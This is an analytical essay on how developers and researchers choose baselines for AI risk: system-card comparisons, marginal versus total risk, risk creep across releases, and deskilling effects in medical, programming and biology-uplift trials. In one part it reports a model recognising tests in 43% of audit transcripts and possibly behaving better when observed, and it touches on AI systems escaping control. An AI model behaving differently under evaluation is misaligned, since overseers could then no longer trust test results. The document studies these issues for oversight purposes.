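|---|---|---|
| It has not reached the threshold for new weapons | The work of a rare specialist, in a world with the AI of 2023 | Fixed |
| It does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | The company's human staff | Fixed, as long as the staff's skills stay the same |
| It has not met the threshold for doubling the pace of research | Progress without significant AI help | Fixed in principle |
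| No expert team's biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The graders' scale | Fixed, but with no stated pass mark |
| Without the model, the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | An earlier model | Moving |
| It recognised tests and acted on this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 | An earlier model | Moving |
| Most participants in two exercises thought their task impossible in 16 hours without the model | The same people without Mythos 5.2 | Unclear |

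In the last row, 13 of 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria gave this answer, as did 14 of 16 working on a task about rare-earth metals. They may have been imagining work with no AI, which would make the result a comparison with a pre-AI baseline, or work with Opus 5.5, which would make it a comparison with the present.

The conclusions in this table mostly use fixed standards, while the most precise numbers compare one model with another. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached the threshold for new weapons, but asks how high a result would have been enough. He calls the improvement over earlier models modest and writes that "the frog continues to boil". The estimated time saved almost doubled, from 8.4 days to 15, but a reader has no way to tell whether the next doubling would matter.

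Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance when it issued version 2.0, because such tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. Its experts now make an overall case that a model falls short of the threshold. This lets them respond to surprises, such as an experiment in which the model gives fluent but impractical advice. It also means their standard for falling short can change from one card to the next.

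Developers can also judge whether a model meets a fixed threshold by comparing it with a previous model. In early September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic later argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This was a reasonable use of recent evidence, and the company also reran its full set of tests. But any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would have carried over to the judgment about Opus 5.5, and a developer could argue for many models in a row that each differs only modestly from the one before.

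Anthropic's figures on test awareness show an easy way for a card to avoid this problem. They cover three earlier models as well as the new one: 32% for Opus 5 in July, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. All four models were given the same test, so readers can add the increases of 3, 1 and 7 percentage points to get a total of 11. The increase matters for the other results too, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. According to cheema, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

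Comparisons with previous models can also hide small losses. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 5 in handling harmful requests, although Opus 5.5 gave a slightly lower share of harmless answers to single requests. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence campaigns.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour, from very low to low. It did so because disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had increased uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 received the new rating in September. It might still have passed a comparison with its predecessor, because the new information cast doubt on both. Absolute labels can therefore reflect bad news about the baseline itself, if the people using them are willing to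 change them. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were also rated low, so a later reader who starts with their cards will not see that the rating was once very low.

### What the documents leave out

A framework shows which comparison a developer intends to make, and a system card shows the comparisons it chose to publish, but neither shows which one persuaded the people who approved the release. For example, a clause about competitors specifies when a company may lower its safeguards, but not whether anyone has proposed doing so or how often a colleague objected.

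Anthropic based its November decision about automated research on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for those models, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore knows that Anthropic considers the threshold met, but not which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

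In its first filing to investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The 10 November version included the decision that the threshold had been met and no longer contained the statement that no current model exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

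A company can also act more cautiously than its documents suggest. The February rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed the implied promise to pause, and the company clarified in April only that it remained free to do so. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that the company wanted stronger protection against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A reader of the policy alone could not have predicted the pause or known which baseline Amodei would use in January to decide whether to end it.

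## Whether each release should be judged by its marginal risk

When Amodei decides in January whether Anthropic should resume its releases, he will not be able to undo the release of models that people already use. He can only choose whether to release the next one. The difference in danger between releasing it and not releasing it is the model's marginal risk relative to the present. Critics of marginal risk mostly accept that this difference matters. They object that if every developer considers only the risk it adds, nobody decides how much risk there should be in total.

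### How marginal risk entered the debate

Much of the discussion goes back to a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that people could use these models to run scams, plan biological attacks or make fake sexual images. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens and still add little danger, if the same information is on Wikipedia. Some of them had already urged policymakers to think in terms of marginal risk in an earlier brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. They now proposed six steps for anyone assessing a possible misuse:

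1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier studies checked against these steps were incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the dangers, but this did not mean that the dangers were small.

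Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for AI that searches software for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and many of the models ran on a phone. A marginal comparison can therefore count against a release as well as for it.

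Such a comparison can also go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find security flaws automatically. By April 2026, Anthropic was letting only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, a closed model.

### When withholding a model protects nobody

If people can get the same help just as easily from another model, a developer that withholds its own deprives users of the benefits and makes nobody safer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build this reasoning into rules for open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Under their rules, an open model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that only matches them needs standard tests,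 and one well below them needs simplified checks.

Because this baseline moves with the best closed models, an open model that would need an audit today could qualify for simplified checks next year without having changed. That is reasonable if a closed model offers the same people the same help. But a closed model's developer can monitor users and block some of them, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of an open model by training it further. They also set red lines for unacceptable outcomes, and a developer must suspend the release of any model that crosses one.

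Biologists sometimes reason the same way. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict regulation. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline or aircraft maker persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

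### Whether anyone can estimate absolute risk

People who want to replace an existing process with AI often cannot find out how many mistakes either one makes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, give several reasons. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done on bail. A supplier's fraud may come to light only years after an official approved the contract. A thorough check can cost too much, and some organisations would rather not measure how well their staff perform. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two systems directly:

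marginal risk = *R*(new system) − *R*(existing system)

Here *R* is a list of separate scores for matters such as safety, fairness, privacy and cost. In one example, two people grade each application an organisation receives, and the organisation wants to replace one of the graders with a language model. Nobody knows the right grades, but an assessor can measure how often each system contradicts itself or changes a grade when someone rewords the application.

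In this method, one system beats another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. So if assessors keep the same measures and make no errors, a series of replacements can't produce a gradual decline on any measure. But the measures are only substitutes for accuracy, and a grader that makes the same mistake every time would score well for consistency.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the existing system's risk is acceptable, but admit that people often accept it only because it has caused no major failure or because they have nothing better. Once the organisation installs the language model, it becomes the existing system, and the next assessor may accept its risk for the same reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting results against several baselines, including people working without AI. An organisation that kept this human baseline for later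 replacements could still see how far it had moved from that baseline.

Some industries have absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the US, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they still have to judge marginal changes in risk within an absolute limit. But these limits apply per flight-hour or per plant, so the total risk can still rise with the number of flights or plants.

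AI developers lack the long records of failures that engineers use to set such limits, but this is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk that would exist if nobody used language models, which researchers estimate from past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. They then estimate how much risk the models add. Adding the two estimates gives the absolute risk, at least for dangers with a history, such as cyberattacks.

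There is no history of AI systems escaping human control from which to estimate the risk. In a world without AI, that risk is zero, so the marginal risk relative to that world equals the absolute risk and is no easier to estimate. A developer could make the estimate easier by using another AI model as the baseline, but it would then learn only which of the two models was more dangerous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a similar division. When AI worsens an existing danger, it usually makes more sense to limit the increase in risk than the total, since a developer can't be expected to answer for every cyberattack. The total matters if AI creates the danger. The paper adds that a limit on the increase should count cases instead of percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

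### How far society adapts

An old baseline can also overstate the danger if people have since learned to protect themselves. Email filters now catch scams written by AI as well as those written by people, and programmers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is to consider new defences, because an assessor who considers only existing ones may miss those people will build in response.

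Tse and colleagues go further and make the threshold for a dangerous model depend on how well society can withstand harm. Their examples of ways to improve this include better cybersecurity, lessons in spotting misinformation, and compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order. A model with the same abilities could then be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. They add that this works only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

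Suppose scammers sent 1,000 messages a day in 2021, and filters stopped 90% of them, so 100 got through. With AI, the scammers now send 3,000, but better filters stop 97%, so 90 get through. The number of messages sent has tripled since 2021, while the number that reach people has fallen slightly. Both comparisons use the same fixed baseline. The adaptation argument is therefore mainly a reason to measure harm as well as what a model can do, and it doesn't require moving the baseline.

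Nobody can count the harm from a rare catastrophe until it is too late, so developers have to set limits on what models can do. Those limits should sometimes change as defences improve, and a developer that changes one can say which defence justified it. People can also adapt merely by getting used to a problem, as Twitter users did with unusual weather, which leaves them no safer.

### Whether restraint hands over the lead

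When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The less careful companies would have the most advanced models, and the careful one would have less influence over how the technology developed.

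The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest American developers, raises a related objection to fixed baselines in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A standard fixed in 2023 could handicap a developer whose rivals accept weaker safeguards, and the developer might not be able to keep to it unless the rest of the industry did too. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a limit from 2023 may no longer fit the dangers people face.

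The argument about the lead is sound if the developer is more careful than those who would overtake it, and if its restraint would not slow them down. But every developer can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies take into account the risks they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

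Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's commitments about competitors do not cover a close race with less careful companies, which he considers the most likely situation. The argument for carrying on is also strongest in such a race, so a company that accepts it will seldom find a reason to stop.

The argument applies more to stopping development than to delaying a release. A company that holds back a finished model loses customers and revenue, but it can keep working on the next one. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause general releases suggests that it thinks a company can sometimes delay a release without losing too much.

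### How acceptable additions become an unacceptable total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the main argument against using existing AI models as the baseline. Each new model may look safe beside those already available, while the combined risk from AI development becomes unacceptable. The paper would still let developers use marginal risk, but it recommends that they say which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes too high. The last recommendation is the most demanding, because developers would need a way to lower the combined risk, such as withdrawing models or strengthening safeguards on those already in use.

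The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual increase "risk creep" and accepts that marginal assessments may allow it, even though several of its members use them. It adds that a single irresponsible release can move the baseline for every other developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with available ones is useful but should not be the only comparison, because total risk could then grow exponentially. That would happen if each release could add a percentage of the current risk, as in the example of the twenty releases. If each could add only a fixed amount, the total would grow linearly, but still without an upper limit.

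A developer can also avoid a limit on the added risk of each release by dividing a large increase into smaller steps. If the limit is 5%, a model 20% riskier than the last one would fail. Four successive releases that each added 4.7% would pass and reach the same level of risk, and the developer could publish all four in the time needed to prepare the single one. A limit on each developer's yearly increase would prevent this, but it wouldn't limit the combined increase from several developers. If ten developers could each raise the total risk by 1% a month, it would rise by over 10% a month and more than triple in a year.

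These warnings describe what could happen if developers judged releases only by marginal risk. None includes a measurement showing that total risk has risen this way, and a real developer may have other rules that would prevent it. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers use such different baselines that a rise across the industry could go undetected.

### When weaker safeguards would leave misuse unchanged

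If a competitor has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a developer may argue that weakening its own would make no difference. To support that argument, the developer has to know what the competitor's model can do and how well it is protected. Developers find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A developer that relies on a rival's published results may overestimate what the rival's model can do, and may not know about all of its safeguards.

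Even with perfect information, total misuse would stay the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People who want to do harm know about the competitor's riskier model | They may have heard only of the better-known model, which would become useful to them if its developer weakened its safeguards |
| They can easily switch to it | An open model may need expensive hardware or technical skill, while they may already use the other developer's app |
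| They gain nothing by using both models | One model may be good at what the other does badly |

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, someone could give a capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and ask a weaker model without safeguards to do the openly harmful part. The argument works best when the competitor's model is famous, free, easy to run and better at every relevant task. A developer could check each of these before relying on the argument.

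### Why accidents grow with the number of users

The three conditions concern people who look for the most dangerous model. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for it and was probably using their usual model. A rival's less safe model does not harm that person, so weakening the safeguards on the model they use could still make a difference even if the rival's model is already available.

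Suppose a small developer has 10 million users and its model seriously harms 20 in every million each year, or 200 people. A larger developer has 100 million users, and its model harms 5 in every million, or 500 people. If the larger developer relaxes its safeguards until its model harms 19 in every million, each of its users is still slightly safer than the small developer's users. But its model now harms 1,900 people a year, and the total for both developers rises from 700 to 2,100.

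A rule that only required a developer to stay safer than its worst competitor would allow this change. OpenAI's clause on competitors also forbids any meaningful rise in severe harm, but this would prevent the change only if OpenAI counts many separate injuries, and not just single catastrophes, as severe harm.

### Three developers with one small risk each

Williams and colleagues think another dangerous model is even less likely to leave the total risk unchanged when the risk is that people lose control of an AI system. If one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double that chance. The table extends their example to three developers and shows how much the total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent. All the figures are invented.

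| | Independent risks of 1% each | Independent risks of 50% each | A 1% risk from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with one developer | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Total with two | 1.99% | 75% | 1% |
| Total with three | 2.97% | 87.5% | 1% |
| Added by each, given the other two | 0.98 points | 12.5 points | 0 points |
| Sum of those three additions | 2.94 points | 37.5 points | 0 points |

When the risks are small and independent, each of the three developers adds almost as much risk as it would alone. If one stopped, the total would fall by about a third, so that developer could not claim that its restraint would protect nobody. But under a limit of one percentage point of added risk per decision, all three would pass, even if people would refuse a total above 2%.

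In the second column, each developer adds less risk than it would alone because the other two would probably cause the disaster anyway. Each developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller as the overall risk grows, though few people would accept even a 12.5-point increase.

In the last column, all three developers use the same training method, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that leads to disaster. Each can truthfully say that it adds no risk as long as the other two continue, but if all three stopped, the risk would disappear. Real developers probably fall between the first and last columns, since they use similar methods but also make their own mistakes. The total risk would be higher than the table shows if competition made developers less careful or if systems that escaped control helped one another, and both could happen.

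Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some countries, courts would hold every owner liable, much as Parfit would have blamed each of his thousand torturers. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster might not escape liability by proving that two others would have caused it anyway.

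### One release and the whole series

Separating the decision about one release from the decision about whether releases should continue removes most of the disagreement. The two approaches can still conflict, for example if one rule lets each release add up to 0.1 percentage points of risk and another limits the total to 2%.

| Total risk before the release | Risk the release adds | Limit on the addition | Limit on the total |
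|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | Passes | Passes |
| 1% | 0.5 points | Fails | Passes |
| 1.98% | 0.05 points | Passes | Fails |
| 2.5% | 0 points | Passes | Already exceeded |

In the second row, only the limit on added risk stops a large increase that might bring little benefit. In the third, only the limit on total risk stops the release, and the developer would first have to reduce risk elsewhere, as a new factory must cut pollution elsewhere when an area has used up its allowance. A developer can apply both limits and release only models that meet both.

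The last row is harder to judge because the total risk is already too high, but stopping a release that adds none would not lower it. The judges in the salmon case drew a similar distinction when they allowed an agency to act in ways that left the fish no worse off. Allowing this release could be reasonable if somebody else were reducing the total risk and the developer had good evidence that its model added none, though the conditions for such evidence are hard to meet.

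A decision can change only what it causes, and this also applies to a decision about a whole series of releases. If ten more releases would each add 0.15 points to the total, someone who can decide only about the next one is right to consider 0.15 points, but someone who can decide about all ten should consider the combined 1.5. The case for marginal risk is therefore convincing for judging a single release, but it is not a reason to avoid deciding about the series.

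### Who could decide about the series

A developer can decide how much further to go with its own models, as well as whether to make the next release. Anthropic already has its Risk Reports, and Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to review periodically whether several releases together have changed the right threshold for the next one. A board could use either kind of review to make the larger decision, but it would have no power over competitors, and its own company would bear the losses from stopping.

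Developers could also act together. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that each could promise safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough information for others to check. That would stop safeguards from getting weaker, but the total risk could still rise as models became more capable and gained more users. In June 2025 the forum had six members, all American, and it could not bind companies like Z.AI.

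Williams and colleagues think total risk is more likely to rise unnoticed if no regulator or other body watches it. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers, researchers, outside evaluators, and standards and intergovernmental bodies should make risks comparable across the industry. They class the problem as a failure to apply methods that experts already agree on. That seems optimistic, because AI risks still have no common unit.

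Measuring the total risk is partly a technical task, but choosing how much to accept is a value judgment. The Frontier Model Forum itself says this choice needs public debate and can't be left to developers. An elected government has the best claim to set the limit, and could have a regulator refuse releases that would exceed it. The government would still need agreements with other governments, because people can download an open model from almost anywhere. The regulator would also have to step in before the total reached the limit, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released.

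## Comparison groups changed by earlier AI deployments

A regulator that wants to limit the total change from a series of releases has to measure that change. The most direct way is to compare people who use AI with people who do not, but this works only if earlier AI has not affected the people who do not use it. For example, a doctor who switches off an AI tool she has been using may not work like a doctor who never had one.

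Earlier deployments can affect a comparison group in three ways. People may lose a skill, they may refuse to work without AI, or their ordinary tools may come to include it. Each distorts the next measurement differently:

| Effect of earlier AI on the comparison group | Likely error in measuring the next system |
|---|---|
| People have become worse at working without AI | It seems more useful than it would have beside the original group |
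| People refuse to work without AI, especially where it helps them most | It seems less useful than it is, because the study lacks those people and tasks |
| People's ordinary tools now include AI | It seems a smaller change from the pre-AI world than it is, though the figure may be right for today |

### Detection rates in Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

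In late 2021, four Polish centres began a trial of an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

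Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors could not opt out of the comparison because they did not control whether the AI was on, and they used high-definition colonoscopes in both periods. The results could still reflect a change in how they worked or in something else. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the tool and paid less attention without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

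The most serious rival explanation is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. This could partly be chance, because unusually high results tend to be followed by results closer to the average.

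Some of the other changes should have raised detection. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and more were sedated. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. The study shows that detection fell, but it is only plausible that the AI caused the fall.

### How the lower rate flatters the next tool

Doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Suppose a company now develops a new tool with which they would find them in 27%. The table shows how both tools would look beside each of the two rates without AI:

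| Baseline | Existing tool (25.3%) | Invented new tool (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors without AI after it arrived (22.4%) | 29 more patients per 1,000 | 46 more per 1,000 |
| The doctors before AI arrived (28.4%) | 31 fewer per 1,000 | 14 fewer per 1,000 |

A trial that randomly assigned today's patients to the new tool or to no AI would show a clear benefit. That result would correctly describe the effect of the same doctor turning the tool on now, but it would not show whether patients are better off than before the centres bought any AI. On these figures, they would be slightly worse off. For the existing tool, the shortfall from the old rate was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may be due to chance.

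The same problem could affect completed trials. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that the examinations without AI in such trials represented normal care, since the doctors were also using AI on other patients. If those doctors' detection rate without AI had fallen by the full 6 points, AI would have added only about 2 points to the original rate. Nobody has shown a fall that large in those trials, and the rate would have had little time to fall where doctors had barely used the tool.

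### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

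| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a moderate loss, from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

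The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Both results could be correct if doctors become less attentive during the period when they use AI and recover after they stop. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also cite a three-year observational study in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

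There is therefore little evidence so far of a lasting loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish one. But even a temporary loss is enough to distort a trial of the next tool, because the comparison group will usually be doctors who still use AI the rest of the week.

The Norwegian trial avoided this problem by measuring doctors before they had used the tool. AI gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit over that baseline. This fits the suspicion that earlier trials overstated the tools' benefits, although doctors who were already skilled may have had less to gain.

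### Programmers who would not work without AI

In software, the clearest problem has been developers refusing to work without AI. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

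METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Unlike in the first trial, tasks took less time with AI, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it considered the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to take part if they had to do half their work without AI.

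Developers who did take part often kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. When METR asked, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some also left tasks unfinished when these were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of them.

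Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 2 hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial includes only the other eight, which take 80 hours without AI and 72 with it, so the measured saving is 10%.

METR's surveys show that developers withheld tasks, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low as a result. The reason developers withheld tasks is less certain. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers may have been willing to work without AI only at the higher rate. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI, but it did not test the two explanations separately.

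Loss of skill would push the estimate the other way. A researcher on the first trial wrote on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that long experience with AI might make developers worse at programming without it. The trial would then measure a larger speedup even if the AI were no better. Suppose the developer in the example is out of practice and now needs 12 hours per task without AI. With all ten tasks, the trial would show a saving of 37%. If the developer also withheld the best two tasks, it would show a saving of 25% (72 hours instead of 96), which is almost right, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. METR's trials don't show whether any developer has lost skill this way.

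### METR's search for another design

METR is considering several new designs, each of which deals with only part of the problem:

| Design | What it would improve | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers might agree to work without AI and keep to the rules | A short experiment covers less of a developer's normal work |
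| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers could not withhold tasks | The tasks might not be ones they would normally do |
| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Nobody would have to choose tasks with a possible ban in mind | Even more developers might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise |

METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) estimated time savings from one month of transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. The transcripts left out work with other AI tools. They also recorded only what people did with AI, so any estimate of time saved depends on a judgement about how long the work would have taken without it.

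From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI. Value can differ from speed when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week without it, but that they would never have built otherwise. A comparison of times would count a week saved, whereas the survey can count the chart's worth to the researcher. But the survey relies on people's own estimates of what they would have achieved without AI, and the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

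Once hardly anyone at a developer does research without AI, company thresholds that refer to such research depend on the same kind of estimate.

### What "internet only" means in a biology trial

Researchers who study whether AI could help people make biological weapons often recruit novices because they lack the necessary skills. One group gets AI and the other gets only the internet, and the difference in their success is called uplift. The internet now contains a great deal of AI, so researchers have to decide how much of it to remove from the second group's internet access.

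*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Seventy-seven could use the leading language models of the time, and 76 had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the steps, so the results are compatible with a modest benefit.

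The internet group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but firewalls blocked every language-model tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. Four of the 76 reported using AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

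Secret use on that scale would have made little difference. Suppose AI would raise success from 20% to 40%, and 5% of the comparison group used it as freely as the AI group. Success in the comparison group would rise to 21%, and the measured benefit would shrink from 20 percentage points to 19. If half the group used AI, the measured benefit would fall to 10 points.

Refusal does not seem to have been a problem either. Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the language-model group left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers paid participants by the hour, and the novices had no habit of using AI for laboratory work to give up.

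Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a lighter form of control in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of computer-based problems. They told participants without AI to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers recorded all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Such use would normally lead them to understate the benefit, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

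### Three versions of the internet

"Internet only" can mean at least three things in 2026: the internet of 2021, before ChatGPT; today's internet with the AI features blocked, as in both of these trials; or today's internet as people normally use it, with AI answers at the top of a search page.

Blocking AI features does not fully shield a comparison group from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that people also use AI to write online content, so the group may read AI-written text on ordinary web pages. It suggests restricting certain search engines or websites, and notes that participants may use AI at home after a session. These restrictions also cannot remove what participants have already learned from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most studies to recruit college students, who probably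 already know something about AI systems.

In Hong's trial, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The course made the comparison fairer by giving both groups the same starting point. But it also meant that the internet group, which served as the comparison, consisted of people who knew how to use AI and had to work without it, rather than people who had never encountered it.

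Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of novices could complete a task with the internet of 2021, 8% with an ordinary search engine in 2026, and 12% with a new model. The new model adds 7 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline of 2021 and 4 over the 2026 baseline. A trial that blocks AI summaries in search results may measure an effect close to 7 points, but it can't confirm that its internet group still succeeds at the 2021 rate.

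Published descriptions often leave unclear whether the baseline includes earlier AI tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a pre-release model with "existing public tools", which in that study meant internet access. By 2026, public tools also included many chatbots, so the phrase could equally describe a baseline that includes them. The researchers tried to give their three groups similar proportions of people at each level of experience with language models. This makes the groups comparable with one another, but not with people in 2021.

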